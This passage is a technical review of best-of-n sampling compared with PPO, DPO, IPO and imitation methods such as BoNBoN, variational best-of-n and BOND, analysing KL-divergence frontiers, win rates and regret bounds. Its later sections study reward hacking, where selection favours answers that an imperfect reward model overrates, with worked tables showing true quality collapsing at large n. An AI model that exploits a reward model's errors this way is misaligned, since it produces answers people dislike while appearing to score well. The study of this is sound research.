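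In *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, PPO and the paper's new algorithm ended training with very similar reward and KL divergence, on both summaries and dialogues. The researchers reused settings tuned for PPO, so the new algorithm may have had room to improve.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* compares best-of-n with the exact optimum of the reinforcement learning objective. The researchers drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They ran best-of-n for n up to 8,192, where the formula gives a KL divergence of 8 nats. For the optimum, they reweighted the same answers by the exponential of the proxy score and computed the KL divergence directly from the weights.

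As the proxy's training data increased from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the highest gold reward for both best-of-n and the exponential tilt grew as a constant plus a multiple of √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. With the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation for best-of-n and 99.1% for the exponential tilt. The rewards are compared at each method's own peak, not at equal KL divergence, but their similarity still suggests that the reinforcement learning objective is not what makes PPO so different from best-of-n. Adding a PPO-trained policy to the same plot would show how much reward is lost in training.

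Even with these studies, most of the direct evidence that best-of-n beats reinforcement learning at equal KL divergence comes from PPO experiments done in 2022 and 2023 on models far smaller than today's.

### Imperfect optimization

PPO's optimum is the exponential tilt, which has the highest average training reward of any policy at the same KL divergence. So if another policy has a higher average training reward than PPO at the same KL divergence, PPO missed its optimum. Best-of-n has a higher average than PPO in the length experiment, if lengths are close to log-normal. Gao and colleagues' proxy scores also show that PPO missed its optimum, since PPO needed more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach a similar proxy score.

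Gao and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero in most PPO runs and varied the amount of training instead. One might suspect that PPO fell short because nothing in its objective discouraged KL divergence. But early stopping can trace the frontier too, if each update is exact. Suppose that every update finds the policy with the highest average reward, minus 1/η times the KL divergence from the previous policy. By the same algebra as before,

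$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta r(y)}, \quad\text{so}\quad \pi_t(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\eta t\, r(y)}.$$

With perfect training, the policy after every step is an exponential tilt of the reference model, so it has the highest average reward possible at its KL divergence. If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, the gain after t steps of size η is ηt and the KL divergence is (ηt)²/2. Gao and colleagues found that PPO's KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, and contrasted this with best-of-n, where it grows slowly, roughly as log n. The quadratic growth isn't a sign that PPO uses KL divergence inefficiently, because perfect training would show it too.

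Real PPO updates are inexact because PPO estimates them from a limited batch of answers, relies on an imperfect value function, and changes weights that all prompts share. Gao and colleagues' test of the KL penalty shows that this matters. Adding a penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence, so the runs without one must have been below the frontier. The gold score at a given KL divergence did not measurably improve, though they warn that this result may depend on PPO's settings.

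Imperfect optimization is therefore the best-supported explanation. The experiments don't show which part of PPO is responsible. The similar results of PPO and *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* suggest that changing the algorithm may not be enough.

### KL divergence that earns no reward

One form of imperfect optimization is to change an answer's wording, layout or topic in ways that don't affect its score. To see how much KL divergence this uses, divide the reference model's answers to a prompt into 100 equally likely bands, from lowest to highest reward rank. If a policy's answers fall in band b with probability q_b, then

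$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_b q_b \log\frac{q_b}{0.01} + \sum_b q_b\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\,|\,b)\,\big\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\,|\,b)\big).$$

The first sum is the KL divergence from moving answers between bands. The second is the KL divergence from preferring some answers to others within a band. Those preferences can change the win rate by at most one percentage point, because ranks within a band differ by no more than 0.01. For best-of-8, the second sum is below 0.001 nats, because best-of-n selects only by score and so treats answers with nearly equal scores nearly alike.

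A trained model has no such guarantee. Suppose that its answers have the same ranks as those of best-of-8, which has a KL divergence of 1.20 nats, and that training has also shifted its style by 0.01 nats per token in ways unrelated to the reward. This shift, though too small to notice in any one word, adds 2 nats over 200 tokens. The model still wins 88.9% of the time, but that is almost ten points below the 98.5% that best-of-n would achieve at the same total of 3.20 nats.

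Sessa and colleagues provide indirect evidence for this explanation. Their method trains a model to imitate the better of two answers from a lagging copy of itself. They compared updating the copy a little at every step with replacing it every 50 steps. The average reward rose equally fast in both runs, but the KL divergence rose much less with gradual updates. How a model is trained can therefore add KL divergence without adding reward. Testing the explanation for PPO would require splitting its KL divergence into the two sums, but the published curves give only the total.

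### Training on reward and scoring by win rate

A policy that perfectly maximizes reward can have a lower win rate than best-of-n at the same KL divergence. The gap is 2.5 percentage points in the earlier example of best-of-8 with normally distributed scores. This difference between maximizing reward and maximizing win rate can't explain any of the reward plots, where it would put PPO ahead.

The difference between the reward optimum and best-of-n might explain part of the gap between PPO and best-of-n in Mudgal and colleagues' helpfulness experiment, but probably only a small part. Their reward was the logarithm of a probability between 0 and 1 from the reward model. If those probabilities were spread evenly over that range on every prompt, the reward would equal the log of the reward rank, and the exact optimum for PPO would be best-of-n. The real probabilities were surely less even, but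 a logarithmic reward adds little for outstanding answers, where the reward optimum and best-of-n usually differ most.

A direct test would be to train PPO twice, once on the raw score and once on the rank, and compare the win rates at equal KL divergence. Sessa and colleagues trained with a rank-based reward, but they also changed the rest of the algorithm.

### KL divergence measured in two ways

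Finally, the best-of-n curves may be plotted at the wrong KL divergence. Gao et al. and Mudgal et al. calculated it from the formula, which can only overstate it, so correcting any error would widen the gap between best-of-n and PPO.

Averaging the log density ratio over a PPO policy's own answers gives an unbiased estimate of its KL divergence, usually with little random error. For a policy on the reward frontier with normally distributed scores, the variance of the log ratio is twice the KL divergence. At 3.2 nats, the standard deviation is about 2.5, so 1,000 answers give a standard error of 0.08 nats. A trained policy's log ratios may vary more, but the error would have to be many times larger to hide a substantial lead, and it would be as likely to favour PPO as best-of-n.

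## How do DPO and models trained to imitate best-of-n compare with it?

A trained model can beat the reference model almost as often as best-of-n does, while generating one answer instead of n. In experiments by Gui and colleagues, a model trained to imitate best-of-8 won about 85% of the time, compared with 88.9% for best-of-8. DPO reached similar win rates, but some of its runs nearly doubled the average length of the answers.

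### A test with a perfect judge

Gui and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, to answer single requests from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and to summarize Reddit posts from OpenAI's TL;DR data. After filtering, they had 106,754 dialogues and 92,831 summarization examples, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. They fine-tuned Pythia on the preferred answers to get the reference model, then drew eight new answers from it for each prompt.

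The experiments used an off-the-shelf reward model as the ground truth to relabel the original pairs, pick the best and worst of each set of eight answers, and evaluate the trained models. Errors in the reward model therefore can't explain any of the results, and any shortfall from best-of-8 came from training.

The baselines were DPO and a variant, identity preference optimization (IPO). DPO training keeps widening the gap between the log density ratios of the preferred and rejected answers, while IPO training moves that gap towards a fixed target, 1/(2β). The researchers trained each method on the original pairs and on the best-and-worst pairs, using four to seven values of β.

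On both tasks, the imitation model had a better trade-off than any rival between win rate and either estimated KL divergence or average length. Its 85% win rate achieves about nine tenths of best-of-8's gain over 50%. DPO and IPO did much better when trained on the best-and-worst pairs than on the original ones, even though the reference model that wrote the new answers was fairly weak.

The imitation model's sample answers are noticeably shorter than those of the models it was compared with. For a question about how to use mirrors to cheat at poker, its full answer was "That's not an appropriate way to learn." The DPO model trained on the original pairs produced a paragraph about bans, arguments and fights.

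Estimated KL divergence barely reflected these differences in length. Gui and colleagues suggest that KL divergence is hard to estimate from a limited sample, but even the exact value could be small when lengths change a lot. Suppose that answer lengths follow an exponential distribution, and that training doubles their mean and changes nothing else. The KL divergence is then 1 − log 2, or 0.31 nats, about a quarter of best-of-8's. A reader would easily notice that answers had doubled in length, but the model would move only slightly along the KL axis of a plot.

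### The loss for imitating best-of-n

The training loss of Gui and colleagues combines fine-tuning on the best answer, w, with an IPO term that compares it with the worst answer, l:

$$-\alpha\log\pi(w) + (1-\alpha)\left(\log\frac{\pi(w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(w)} - \log\frac{\pi(l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(l)} - T_n\right)^2$$

They set α to 0.005, which makes the two terms contribute about equally. The target T_n is the average gap that best-of-n would produce, so it depends only on n. Best-of-n's density ratio at rank u is n u^(n−1), so the gap between the best and worst answers is n − 1 times the difference in log u. The average of −log u is 1/n for the best of n answers and 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n for the worst. Subtracting gives

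$$T_n = (n-1)\left(1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac{1}{n-1}\right).$$

For n = 8, the target is 18.15 nats, which corresponds to β = 0.0275 in IPO. Making β five times larger or smaller either lowered the win rate substantially or changed the length much more.

Fine-tuning on the best answers alone should also work in theory, because with unlimited data its optimum is best-of-n. In practice, Gui and colleagues found that it barely improved on the reference model, and they call it data-inefficient. It is inefficient because training can reduce the average loss by at most the KL divergence of best-of-8 from the reference model, which is 1.20 nats per answer. If an answer has 100 tokens and the model's loss is 1.5 nats per token, the total loss is 150 nats. The useful signal is less than 1% of that, and the random choice of wording in each answer easily obscures it.

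The IPO term has a much stronger signal, but most of its 18.15-nat target comes from the worst answers. Under best-of-8, the log density ratio averages +1.20 for the best answer and −16.95 for the worst. The IPO term depends only on the difference, so a policy could also reach the target by lowering the log probability of the best answer by 5 nats and that of the worst by 23.15. The lost probability then has to go to other answers. Gui and colleagues found that it tended to go to very long ones, and they added the fine-tuning term to keep the best answers likely.

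### The IPO term has a different optimum

Best-of-n minimizes only the fine-tuning term of Gui and colleagues' loss, although they say it minimizes both terms. It produces the right average gap, but the gap varies from pair to pair, with a standard deviation of 8.6 nats for n = 8, and the squared error in the other term penalizes that variation.

For n = 2, setting the derivative of the average squared error to zero shows that the IPO term is minimized by a log density ratio of 2u plus a constant. This is the optimal exponential tilt with c = 2, so it lies exactly on the frontier. Its average squared error is 1/3, compared with 1 for best-of-2, and it wins 65.7% of the time at a KL divergence of 0.15 nats.

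For n = 8, the policy at the minimum is worse than best-of-n. The best of eight answers nearly always comes from the upper half of the ranks and the worst from the lower half, so a policy can get close to the target gap by separating the two halves. A numerical solution gives almost no probability to answers below the median and multiplies the probability of everything in the top 30% by between two and three. This solution resembles a threshold policy and wins about 81% of the time at 0.9 nats, where the highest possible win rate is about 85%.

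The fine-tuning term therefore also helps by pulling the policy back towards best-of-8. The choice of α matters more than it would if both terms had the same optimum.

### Variational best-of-n

Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, imitate best-of-n with reinforcement learning. They minimize the KL divergence of the trained policy from best-of-n, which in the continuous case is

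$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log u(y)] - \log n.$$

Minimizing this is the same as solving the KL-regularized objective with log rank as the reward and β = 1/(n − 1), so PPO can train the model. The ranks come from scoring about 200 reference answers to each prompt in advance. Raising n from 8 to 512 requires no additional samples, because n only sets β.

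Their first experiment used GPT-2, a small language model, to continue movie reviews, with a classifier's probability of positive sentiment as the reward. They trained 32 or 33 models with each method, using different settings, and pooled the results. They then counted how many of each method's runs were on the Pareto front, meaning that no other run beat them on both axes. The table gives each method's share of the front and lists Gui and colleagues' method under its published name, BoNBoN.

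| Method | Front of win rate against KL | Front of average reward against KL |
|---|---|---|
| Variational best-of-n | 50% | 50% |
| DPO | 42% | 10% |
| PPO on the raw reward | 4% | 33% |
| BoNBoN | 4% | 7% |

In the table, DPO has a higher win rate than PPO but a lower average reward. DPO's training data recorded only which review scored higher, not by how much, which suits win rate better than average reward. PPO used the scores directly.

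The shares are less decisive than they look. Those in the first column are consistent with a front of only 24 points, 12 from variational best-of-n and 10 from DPO, and a share of the front doesn't show how far the other runs fell below it. Best-of-n's curve in the plot comes from the formulas for its KL divergence and win rate, so its lead in win rate follows from the theory and the experiment doesn't test it.

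Amini and colleagues also trained Pythia-2.8B to summarize Reddit posts, with n = 100, and scored the summaries with a separate, larger reward model. Best-of-n had the highest win rate, and variational best-of-n came closest to it. The ranking of the trained models depended on the sampling temperature, which makes output less random when set below 1. At temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5, variational best-of-n clearly beat PPO. At 0.75 and 1, the two were about equal, while DPO and BoNBoN fell sharply, and their average reward was near or below the reference model's.

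The results at temperature 1 matter most for a comparison with the frontier, because those answers come from the trained policy unchanged. Lower temperatures change the policy further, and the summarization plots have no KL axis to show by how much. Using log rank as the reward therefore has no clear advantage over the raw score in this experiment.

### BOND

BOND, the method of Sessa and colleagues, adds a second KL divergence to the one that Amini and colleagues minimize, and minimizes a weighted average of the two. The first is an average over the trained policy's answers, so it can be low even if the policy leaves out many of the answers that best-of-n would give. The second, the KL divergence in the other direction, is an average over best-of-n's answers, and minimizing it amounts to fine-tuning on those answers. This spreads the policy's probability over more answers, sometimes too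 many. In a summarization test with T5, equal weights brought both divergences down, while using only one left the other high.

BOND also avoids choosing a large n in advance. If a policy matches best-of-2, taking the better of two of its answers gives best-of-4, and the probability that the result's rank falls below u goes from u² to u⁴. Ten doublings from the original model would give best-of-1,024. Because BOND imitates best-of-2 from a lagging copy of the model, the effective n keeps growing during training. On the T5 task, this approach had the same trade-off between log rank and KL divergence as imitating a fixed n of 4, 8 or 16.

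The version for larger models estimates ranks very roughly. For each prompt, it compares one answer from the policy with two from the lagging copy. The reward is −log 16 if the policy's answer is worse than both, and zero otherwise. The average reward is −2.77(1 − u)², which agrees with log u at the median but penalizes the very worst answers far less. If training maximized this crude reward exactly for one round, without the fine-tuning part, the policy would win 67.6% of the time at 0.21 nats, close to the maximum of 68.3% at that KL divergence.

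In their comparison with REINFORCE on Gemma, the researchers also tested each method's best checkpoint on other tasks. BOND scored 54.2% on GSM8K (school maths problems), against 45.4% for REINFORCE, and 31.2% on GPQA (graduate-level science questions), against 26.6%. BOND's advantage was about one point on two other benchmarks, and it was also small when a Gemini model compared each method's answers with those of Mistral's models. The checkpoints may have had different KL divergences.

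BOND also had a better curve than variational best-of-n with n from 4 to 512. But that comparison used the crude two-sample reward for both methods, because scoring hundreds of answers to each of millions of prompts would have taken too much compute. It therefore doesn't test variational best-of-n as Amini and colleagues designed it. The Gemma plots also leave out best-of-n, so they don't show how much of its performance BOND recovers. The nine tenths from Gui and colleagues' experiment remains the clearest estimate for any of the three methods.

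### Broader comparisons

Best-of-n has been a baseline for DPO since 2023, when Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO and tested it on models with up to 6 billion parameters. They reported that DPO controlled sentiment better than PPO and did at least as well on summaries and dialogue. Amini and colleagues, who took their movie review task from that paper, cite it as one of several studies in which best-of-n often lay on the frontier of reward and KL divergence.

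DPO, IPO and fine-tuning on best-of-n's winners were all in the top group in Spangher and colleagues' benchmark of sixteen algorithms. DPO usually learns from a fixed dataset, but the version in this benchmark collected new preferences during training, so its high rank is weak evidence for ordinary DPO. Spangher and colleagues also describe earlier studies with conflicting results, including one series in which PPO slightly outperformed DPO and another study in which REINFORCE beat both.

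Fine-tuning on winners did well in that ranking, which seems to contradict Gui and colleagues, who gained little from it. Amini and colleagues found that such fine-tuning moved the model too far from the reference model for the reward it gained, which a ranking by win rate alone would not show.

*Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn*, a theoretical paper, compares fine-tuning with best-of-n on a simpler problem, generating strings of bits. It assumes that best-of-n must learn its reward model from data, while fine-tuning learns directly from good outputs. If the models being trained can represent the right answer, fine-tuning learns faster than best-of-n as outputs get longer. If they can't, which method is better depends on how they fail. This doesn't contradict the result that best-of-n is near-optimal, because that result takes the reward as given.

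### Why DPO can fall below the frontier

One reason is that, under Bradley-Terry, DPO targets the tilt by reward, which generally has a lower win rate than the tilt by rank at the same KL divergence.

In Gui and colleagues' experiments, the answer with the higher score always won, so the labels did not follow Bradley-Terry. When the same answer always wins, DPO's loss on the pair is −log σ(β × gap), which keeps falling as the gap grows, for any β. With enough data and training, the model would put all its probability on the best answer. The KL divergence of a DPO run therefore depends on when training stops as well as on β, and the run is not guaranteed to come close to the frontier at any point.

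IPO doesn't have this problem, because its target gap is finite. If both answers in each pair come from the reference model and the judge makes no mistakes, the calculation for n = 2 extends to any β. IPO's exact optimum is then the tilt by rank with c = 1/β, so in theory IPO is on the frontier at every β. With the strongest penalty that Gui and colleagues used on the original pairs, that optimum would win about 86% of the time at a KL divergence of 1 nat. But IPO trained on the original pairs did far worse than the imitation model, so a poor choice of objective can't be the whole explanation.

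The fixed dataset is a more likely cause. The original pairs came from other language models, so the loss gives little information about the answers that Pythia would write. Even with suitable pairs, the losses of DPO and IPO depend only on the answers in the dataset, so two policies can have the same loss but assign different probabilities to every other answer. *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model* shows that the DPO loss may have several minimizers, only one of which recovers the true reward up to a linear change. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* connects fixed data with a related failure, in which a model overfits to errors in the learned reward and its answers get worse. This can happen with DPO too, because its density ratios act as an implicit reward model.

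The drift towards long answers fits this account. DPO, like IPO, can lower the probability of both answers in a pair, and the loss does not rise if that probability shifts to rambling answers outside the dataset.

### Is the advantage of online training real?

Online methods such as PPO and BOND generate answers with the current model during training and score them. Offline methods, including ordinary DPO and BoNBoN, learn from answers collected beforehand. Gui and colleagues acknowledge that online methods seem to perform considerably better, but suggest that the gap "may be artificial". They argue that best-of-n is already almost optimal and that an offline method can learn it. In their experiments, their offline method did far better than DPO and IPO on the standard preference data. They did not test any online methods and leave the direct comparison to future work.

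The theoretical part of this argument is weaker than it looks because it relies on unlimited data. Online and offline training can have the same optimum under that condition, but with limited data the model makes errors on answers it has never seen. If an online model starts to ramble, its rambling answers get low scores and the next update makes them less likely, while an offline model gets no such correction.

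Amini and colleagues come closest to a direct test of online against offline training, since variational best-of-n and BoNBoN imitate the same policy. Variational best-of-n, which trains online, made up 50% of the front of win rate against KL, while BoNBoN, which trains offline, made up 4%. Of the two, only variational best-of-n still performed well on summaries at temperature 1. But DPO, trained offline on six reviews per prompt from the reference model, made up 42% of the same front, so offline training can't by itself explain BoNBoN's poor result. The flaw in the IPO term may have contributed, because it grows with n and the runs went up to n = 512. Amini and colleagues also developed variational best-of-n and may have tuned it more carefully than BoNBoN.

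In BOND's tests on Gemma, giving equal weight to the two parts of its objective produced a better curve of reward against KL than using either part alone. One part is fine-tuning on winners from the lagging copy, which an offline method could also do. The other is training on the policy's own current answers after scoring them.

On this evidence, online training probably does have an advantage, but a smaller one than comparisons with DPO on old preference data suggest. Much of the gap in those comparisons comes from the data, since drawing new pairs from the reference model improved DPO and IPO substantially without online training. Measuring the rest would require training the same model online and offline, with the same reward and number of scored answers, and plotting both results against KL divergence and length.

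## What does the result mean when the reward model is wrong?

The frontier theorem uses the same reward to select an answer and to decide whether it wins. If the reward model is wrong, best-of-n can have a win rate within one percentage point of the frontier, as measured by that model, and still return answers that people dislike. This can happen even if the reward model is rarely wrong, as long as its errors are among the answers it scores highest.

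### One overrated answer in a hundred

Suppose the reward model scores the worst 1% of the reference model's answers to a prompt above all the others. These might be confident, well-organized answers with invented facts. Apart from this, the reward model orders the answers correctly. It picks the better of two random answers 98% of the time, because it errs only when exactly one of them is from that 1%.

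Let u be an answer's rank by the proxy reward. The overrated answers have proxy ranks above 0.99 and true ranks of u − 0.99. Every other answer has a true rank of u + 0.01. Best-of-n returns an overrated answer whenever it draws at least one, so its true win rate is

$$\frac{n}{n+1} + 0.01 - \big(1 - 0.99^n\big).$$

| n | KL (nats) | Proxy win rate | Overrated answers returned | True win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
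| 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% | 2.0% | 65.7% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% | 3.9% | 77.1% |
| 9 | 1.31 | 90.0% | 8.6% | 82.4% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% | 14.9% | 80.3% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% | 47.4% | 52.0% |
| 256 | 4.55 | 99.6% | 92.4% | 8.2% |

The true win rate peaks at n = 9 and is almost as high at n = 10. Best-of-64 is barely better than the reference model, and best-of-256 loses to it in more than nine comparisons out of ten. The proxy win rate keeps rising throughout, so the decline can't be detected from it. Gao and colleagues measured the same rise and fall with trained reward models.

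A better optimizer would not help. The exponential tilt by proxy rank has the highest proxy win rate possible at the KL divergence of best-of-64, but its true win rate is 51.7%.

Where the errors fall in the reward model's ranking matters more than how many there are. If the reward model gave the same bad answers middling scores, best-of-64 would almost never return them, and its true win rate would be 98.5%.

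For small n, we can bound the effect of the reward model's errors without knowing where they are. Best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as likely as it is under the reference model, because its density n u^(n−1) is never above n. So if the reward model misranks a share η of random pairs from the reference model, it misranks at most a share nη of pairs in which one answer comes from best-of-n and the other from the reference model. The true win rate is therefore at least n/(n + 1) − nη. With η = 0.001, errors lower the win rate of best-of-8 by at most 0.8 percentage points. But the judge in Spangher and colleagues' benchmark was wrong about 30% of the time, and at that error rate the lower bound is below 50% for every n.

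### Average reward: tuning n is not enough

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) ask how much true reward any method can get from an imperfect reward model. They consider one prompt, with true rewards between 0 and R. They measure the reward model's error by ε², the average squared difference between its scores and the true rewards over the reference model's answers. A method's regret is the average true reward of a good comparison policy minus that of the method.

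A comparison policy is hard to match if it relies on answers that the reference model rarely gives. To measure this, they take the policy's density ratio and average it over the policy's own answers. Call this average C. They prove that no method can guarantee a regret below ¼√(Cε²), for any limit on C of 16 or more. For best-of-n they prove that, up to a constant factor, the regret is at most

$$\frac{R\,C\,\log(R/\varepsilon)}{n} + \sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

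The part that shrinks with n covers the risk that none of the n draws is as good as the comparison policy's answers. The part that grows comes from errors in the reward model's scores. Since best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as likely, the average squared error over its answers is at most nε², and the average error is at most √n·ε.

Balancing the two parts gives best-of-n a regret of order ε^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. Huang and colleagues prove that no choice of n can improve on this rate in general. The lower limit for all methods is of order ε. Ignoring constants, if ε is 0.001, best-of-n has a regret of 0.01, ten times the lower limit.

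Best-of-n does badly when the reward model makes moderate errors on exactly the answers that best-of-n tends to return. With ε = 0.01, for example, the reward model could overestimate 1% of the answers by 0.1 and score the rest correctly. If those overestimated answers have the highest scores, best-of-100 returns one of them 63% of the time.

Their remedy, InferenceTimePessimism, replaces KL divergence with chi-squared divergence, which is half the average squared difference between the density ratio and 1, taken over the reference model's answers. Chi-squared divergence penalizes large density ratios much more heavily. With β as the strength of the penalty, the optimal policy multiplies the probability of each answer by

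$$\max\!\Big(0,\ \frac{\hat r(y) - a}{\beta}\Big),$$

where r̂ is the proxy score and the constant a makes the probabilities add up to one. The factor grows linearly with the score, whereas an exponential tilt's factor grows exponentially. Best-of-2 is itself a policy of this kind if the score is the proxy rank, since its density is 2u.

To sample from this policy, the method draws n answers and uses their scores to estimate a. It then goes through a batch of answers, accepting each with a probability proportional to its factor, and returns the first one accepted. With a suitable β, the regret is at most a constant times √(Cε²), which matches the lower limit. This guarantee holds for every sufficiently large n, so extra draws do not break it. Huang and colleagues also point out that the usual exponential tilt can fail to meet this guarantee for every choice of β, so a KL penalty is not enough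 protection against a wrong reward model, even with perfect training.

Best-of-n with a well-chosen n has nearly the best possible guarantee when the comparison policy's largest density ratio is not much bigger than its average one. Right-or-wrong tasks are an example. If the reference model is right with probability p, the policy that gives only right answers, in their original proportions, has a density ratio of 1/p for each of them, so the largest and average ratios are equal.

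### True win rate: tuned best-of-n is nearly optimal

Sriraman and Block reach a more favourable conclusion by measuring both the reward model and the method differently. They measure the reward model by its pairwise error η, the share of random pairs of reference answers on which it disagrees with the true reward. A pair counts as half a disagreement if only one of the two rewards is tied. They measure a method by its true win rate against the reference model, so regret becomes the comparison policy's win rate minus the method's.

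They also describe the comparison policy π* differently, by how much of its probability lies above M times the reference model's:

$$\mathcal{E}_M(\pi^*) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big[\max\Big(0,\ \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} - M\Big)\Big].$$

For example, a policy that picks at random from the truly best tenth of answers has a density ratio of 10 on those answers. Its excess is 1 − M/10 when M is below 10, and zero when M is 10 or more.

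Their upper bound on the regret of best-of-n, again up to a constant factor, is

$$n\,\eta\,\log(1/\eta) \;+\; \mathcal{E}_{n/\log(1/\eta)}(\pi^*).$$

The term with η grows with n and measures reward hacking, the selection of answers that score well because of the reward model's errors. The excess term falls with n. It measures how much of the comparison policy's behaviour best-of-n cannot reproduce with only n draws, and it would remain even if the reward model were perfect.

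The proof first trims the comparison policy so that no density ratio exceeds M, which lowers its win rate by at most 𝓔_M. Measuring the trimmed policy's win rate with the proxy instead of the true reward lowers it by at most Mη. Rejection sampling with n draws could approximate the trimmed policy with an error of about e^(−n/M). Best-of-n does at least as well on the proxy as any such procedure, because it picks the highest-scoring draw from the same batch. Switching back to the true reward lowers the win rate of best-of-n by at most nη, and setting M = n/log(1/η) gives the bound.

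Sriraman and Block then show that, for a continuum of answers, no method that samples from the reference model and sees only proxy scores can guarantee a regret below a constant times

$$\inf_M \big\{ M\eta + \mathcal{E}_M(\pi^*) \big\}.$$

The two bounds match except for the logarithm, so best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to that factor. The lower bound holds because a small set of answers may be much better than its proxy scores suggest, and a method that uses only those scores cannot find it. The comparison policy can return answers from that set M times as often as the reference model, so it has a higher win rate.

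These bounds describe how regret scales as the error shrinks, but they provide little information about a typical reward model. The excess term requires an n of about 10 log(1/η) to match the policy that picks from the best tenth. With η = 0.0001, n is 93 and the hacking term is 9 percentage points, ignoring the unknown constant. With η = 0.02, as in the example of overrated answers, n is 40 and the hacking term exceeds 100 points.

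### A variant that does not get worse with more draws

Tuned best-of-n still gets worse when n is too large. Sriraman and Block therefore propose a variant that draws n answers, ranks them by the proxy, and returns a random one from the top n/M, rounded up. The number M controls how selective the method is, and n only how precisely it finds the cut-off. Its regret is at most a constant times

$$\mathcal{E}_M(\pi^*) + M\eta + \frac{1}{n},$$

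so with M fixed the guarantee improves as n grows.

With unlimited draws, this variant is the threshold policy that keeps the top 1/M of the reference model's answers. It treats all of those answers alike, which puts it well below the frontier when the reward is correct but helps when some of them are overrated. The table uses the earlier example with 1% overrated answers and shows each method at the setting with the highest true win rate. All methods except best-of-n have unlimited draws and use the proxy rank as the score.

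| Method | Best setting | KL (nats) | True win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential tilt | c = 10.5 | 1.36 | 81.5% |
| Best-of-n | n = 9 | 1.31 | 82.4% |
| Chi-squared policy | β = 0.029 | 1.62 | 84.8% |
| Top-quantile policy | M = 7 | 1.95 | 86.9% |

The top-quantile policy has a higher true win rate than best-of-n even at equal KL divergence. At 1.31 nats, its true win rate is 83.8%, although its proxy win rate is 3.5 points lower than that of best-of-9. With 256 draws and M = 7, the practical version returns one of the top 37 answers and has a true win rate of 86.7%, compared with 8.2% for ordinary best-of-256.

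The example favours this policy because all the serious errors are at the very top of the ranking. When the top scores are reliable, choosing at random among the top seventh throws away useful information. Sriraman and Block themselves expect ordinary best-of-n to remain the usual choice when n is easy to control, since M also needs tuning.

They also prove that the chi-squared policy's regret in win rate can be larger than the top-quantile policy's by any factor, even with the best β and a small pairwise error.

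### Why the two papers do not contradict each other

The theorems make different assumptions about the reward model's errors, and a small pairwise error does not imply a small squared error, or the reverse. Doubling every correct score leaves the pairwise error at zero but can make the squared error large. If many answers are almost equally good, tiny errors in their scores scramble their order, so the pairwise error is large even though the squared error is small. Sriraman and Block also prove that a small pairwise error does not guarantee a small loss of average reward.

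The two papers also measure loss differently. The cases that Huang and colleagues use against best-of-n involve rare answers with unusually high true reward. Missing such an answer can lower the average reward a lot but changes the win rate very little. When answers can only be right or wrong, average reward and win rate are equivalent, and both papers find tuned best-of-n close to optimal.

The better guide depends on the application. The pairwise assumptions are closer to what anyone can check when the only data are people's choices between answers. Huang and colleagues' warning deserves more weight when the size of a mistake matters, as with medical advice.

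In both papers, "optimal" refers to the worst case over all reward models with a given error and ignores constant factors, so an optimal method need not be on the KL frontier. The top-quantile policy and best-of-n have the same worst-case guarantee for win rate, apart from the logarithm, but only best-of-n is close to the frontier when the reward is correct. The exponential tilt by proxy rank is exactly on the proxy frontier, but its true win rate has the lowest peak of the four methods in the example.

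### Experiments with large n

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on questions with right and wrong answers, using 8,192 draws. The table shows the relative change in GSM8K accuracy over the reference model, Mistral-7B. The reward models are in order of size, from 1.4 billion parameters to about 8 billion.

| Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST | −12.1% | +4.2% |
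| Gemma-RM | +22.5% | +25.4% |
| Llama-RM | +58.3% | +57.3% |
| ArmoRM | +63.7% | +53.2% |

Best-of-n gives worse answers than no selection with the weakest reward model, but beats the cautious method by ten points with the strongest. In one GSM8K question that Huang and colleagues plotted, ArmoRM's highest score for a wrong answer was below its highest score for a right one, so even a huge n was safe. They note that their method can be too conservative in such cases.

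The comparison tunes β but fixes n at a very large value, which disadvantages best-of-n. Huang and colleagues found that the two methods performed similarly when n was well chosen. Their theory predicts this for right-or-wrong tasks, so the experiment does not test the claim that best-of-n is suboptimal for graded rewards. They also ran a smaller test on 128 open-ended questions from AlpacaEval, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but the results were too noisy to show which method was better.

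### Choosing n or softening the selection

Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm, HedgeTune, looks for the n at which the average true reward peaks. It needs a sample of answers with both proxy scores and true rewards. The true rewards might come from a stronger but slower judge. HedgeTune converts the proxy scores to ranks and finds the n at which a small increase in n would no longer change the average true reward. In the example of overrated answers, this gives 9.46, which rounds to the correct 9.

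They support the method with a theorem that the average true reward has at most one peak or trough as n changes. The theorem is too strong as stated. Suppose the true reward equals the proxy rank up to 0.99, drops to zero above that, then jumps to 1 for the top 0.001% of proxy scores. The average true reward rises from 0.49 at n = 1 to 0.81 at n = 9, falls to 0.01 at n = 1,000, and is almost 1 at n = 1,000,000. The average has at most one peak if the true reward rises and then falls as proxy rank increases. That is a plausible pattern for reward hacking, but one should check it before relying on the algorithm.

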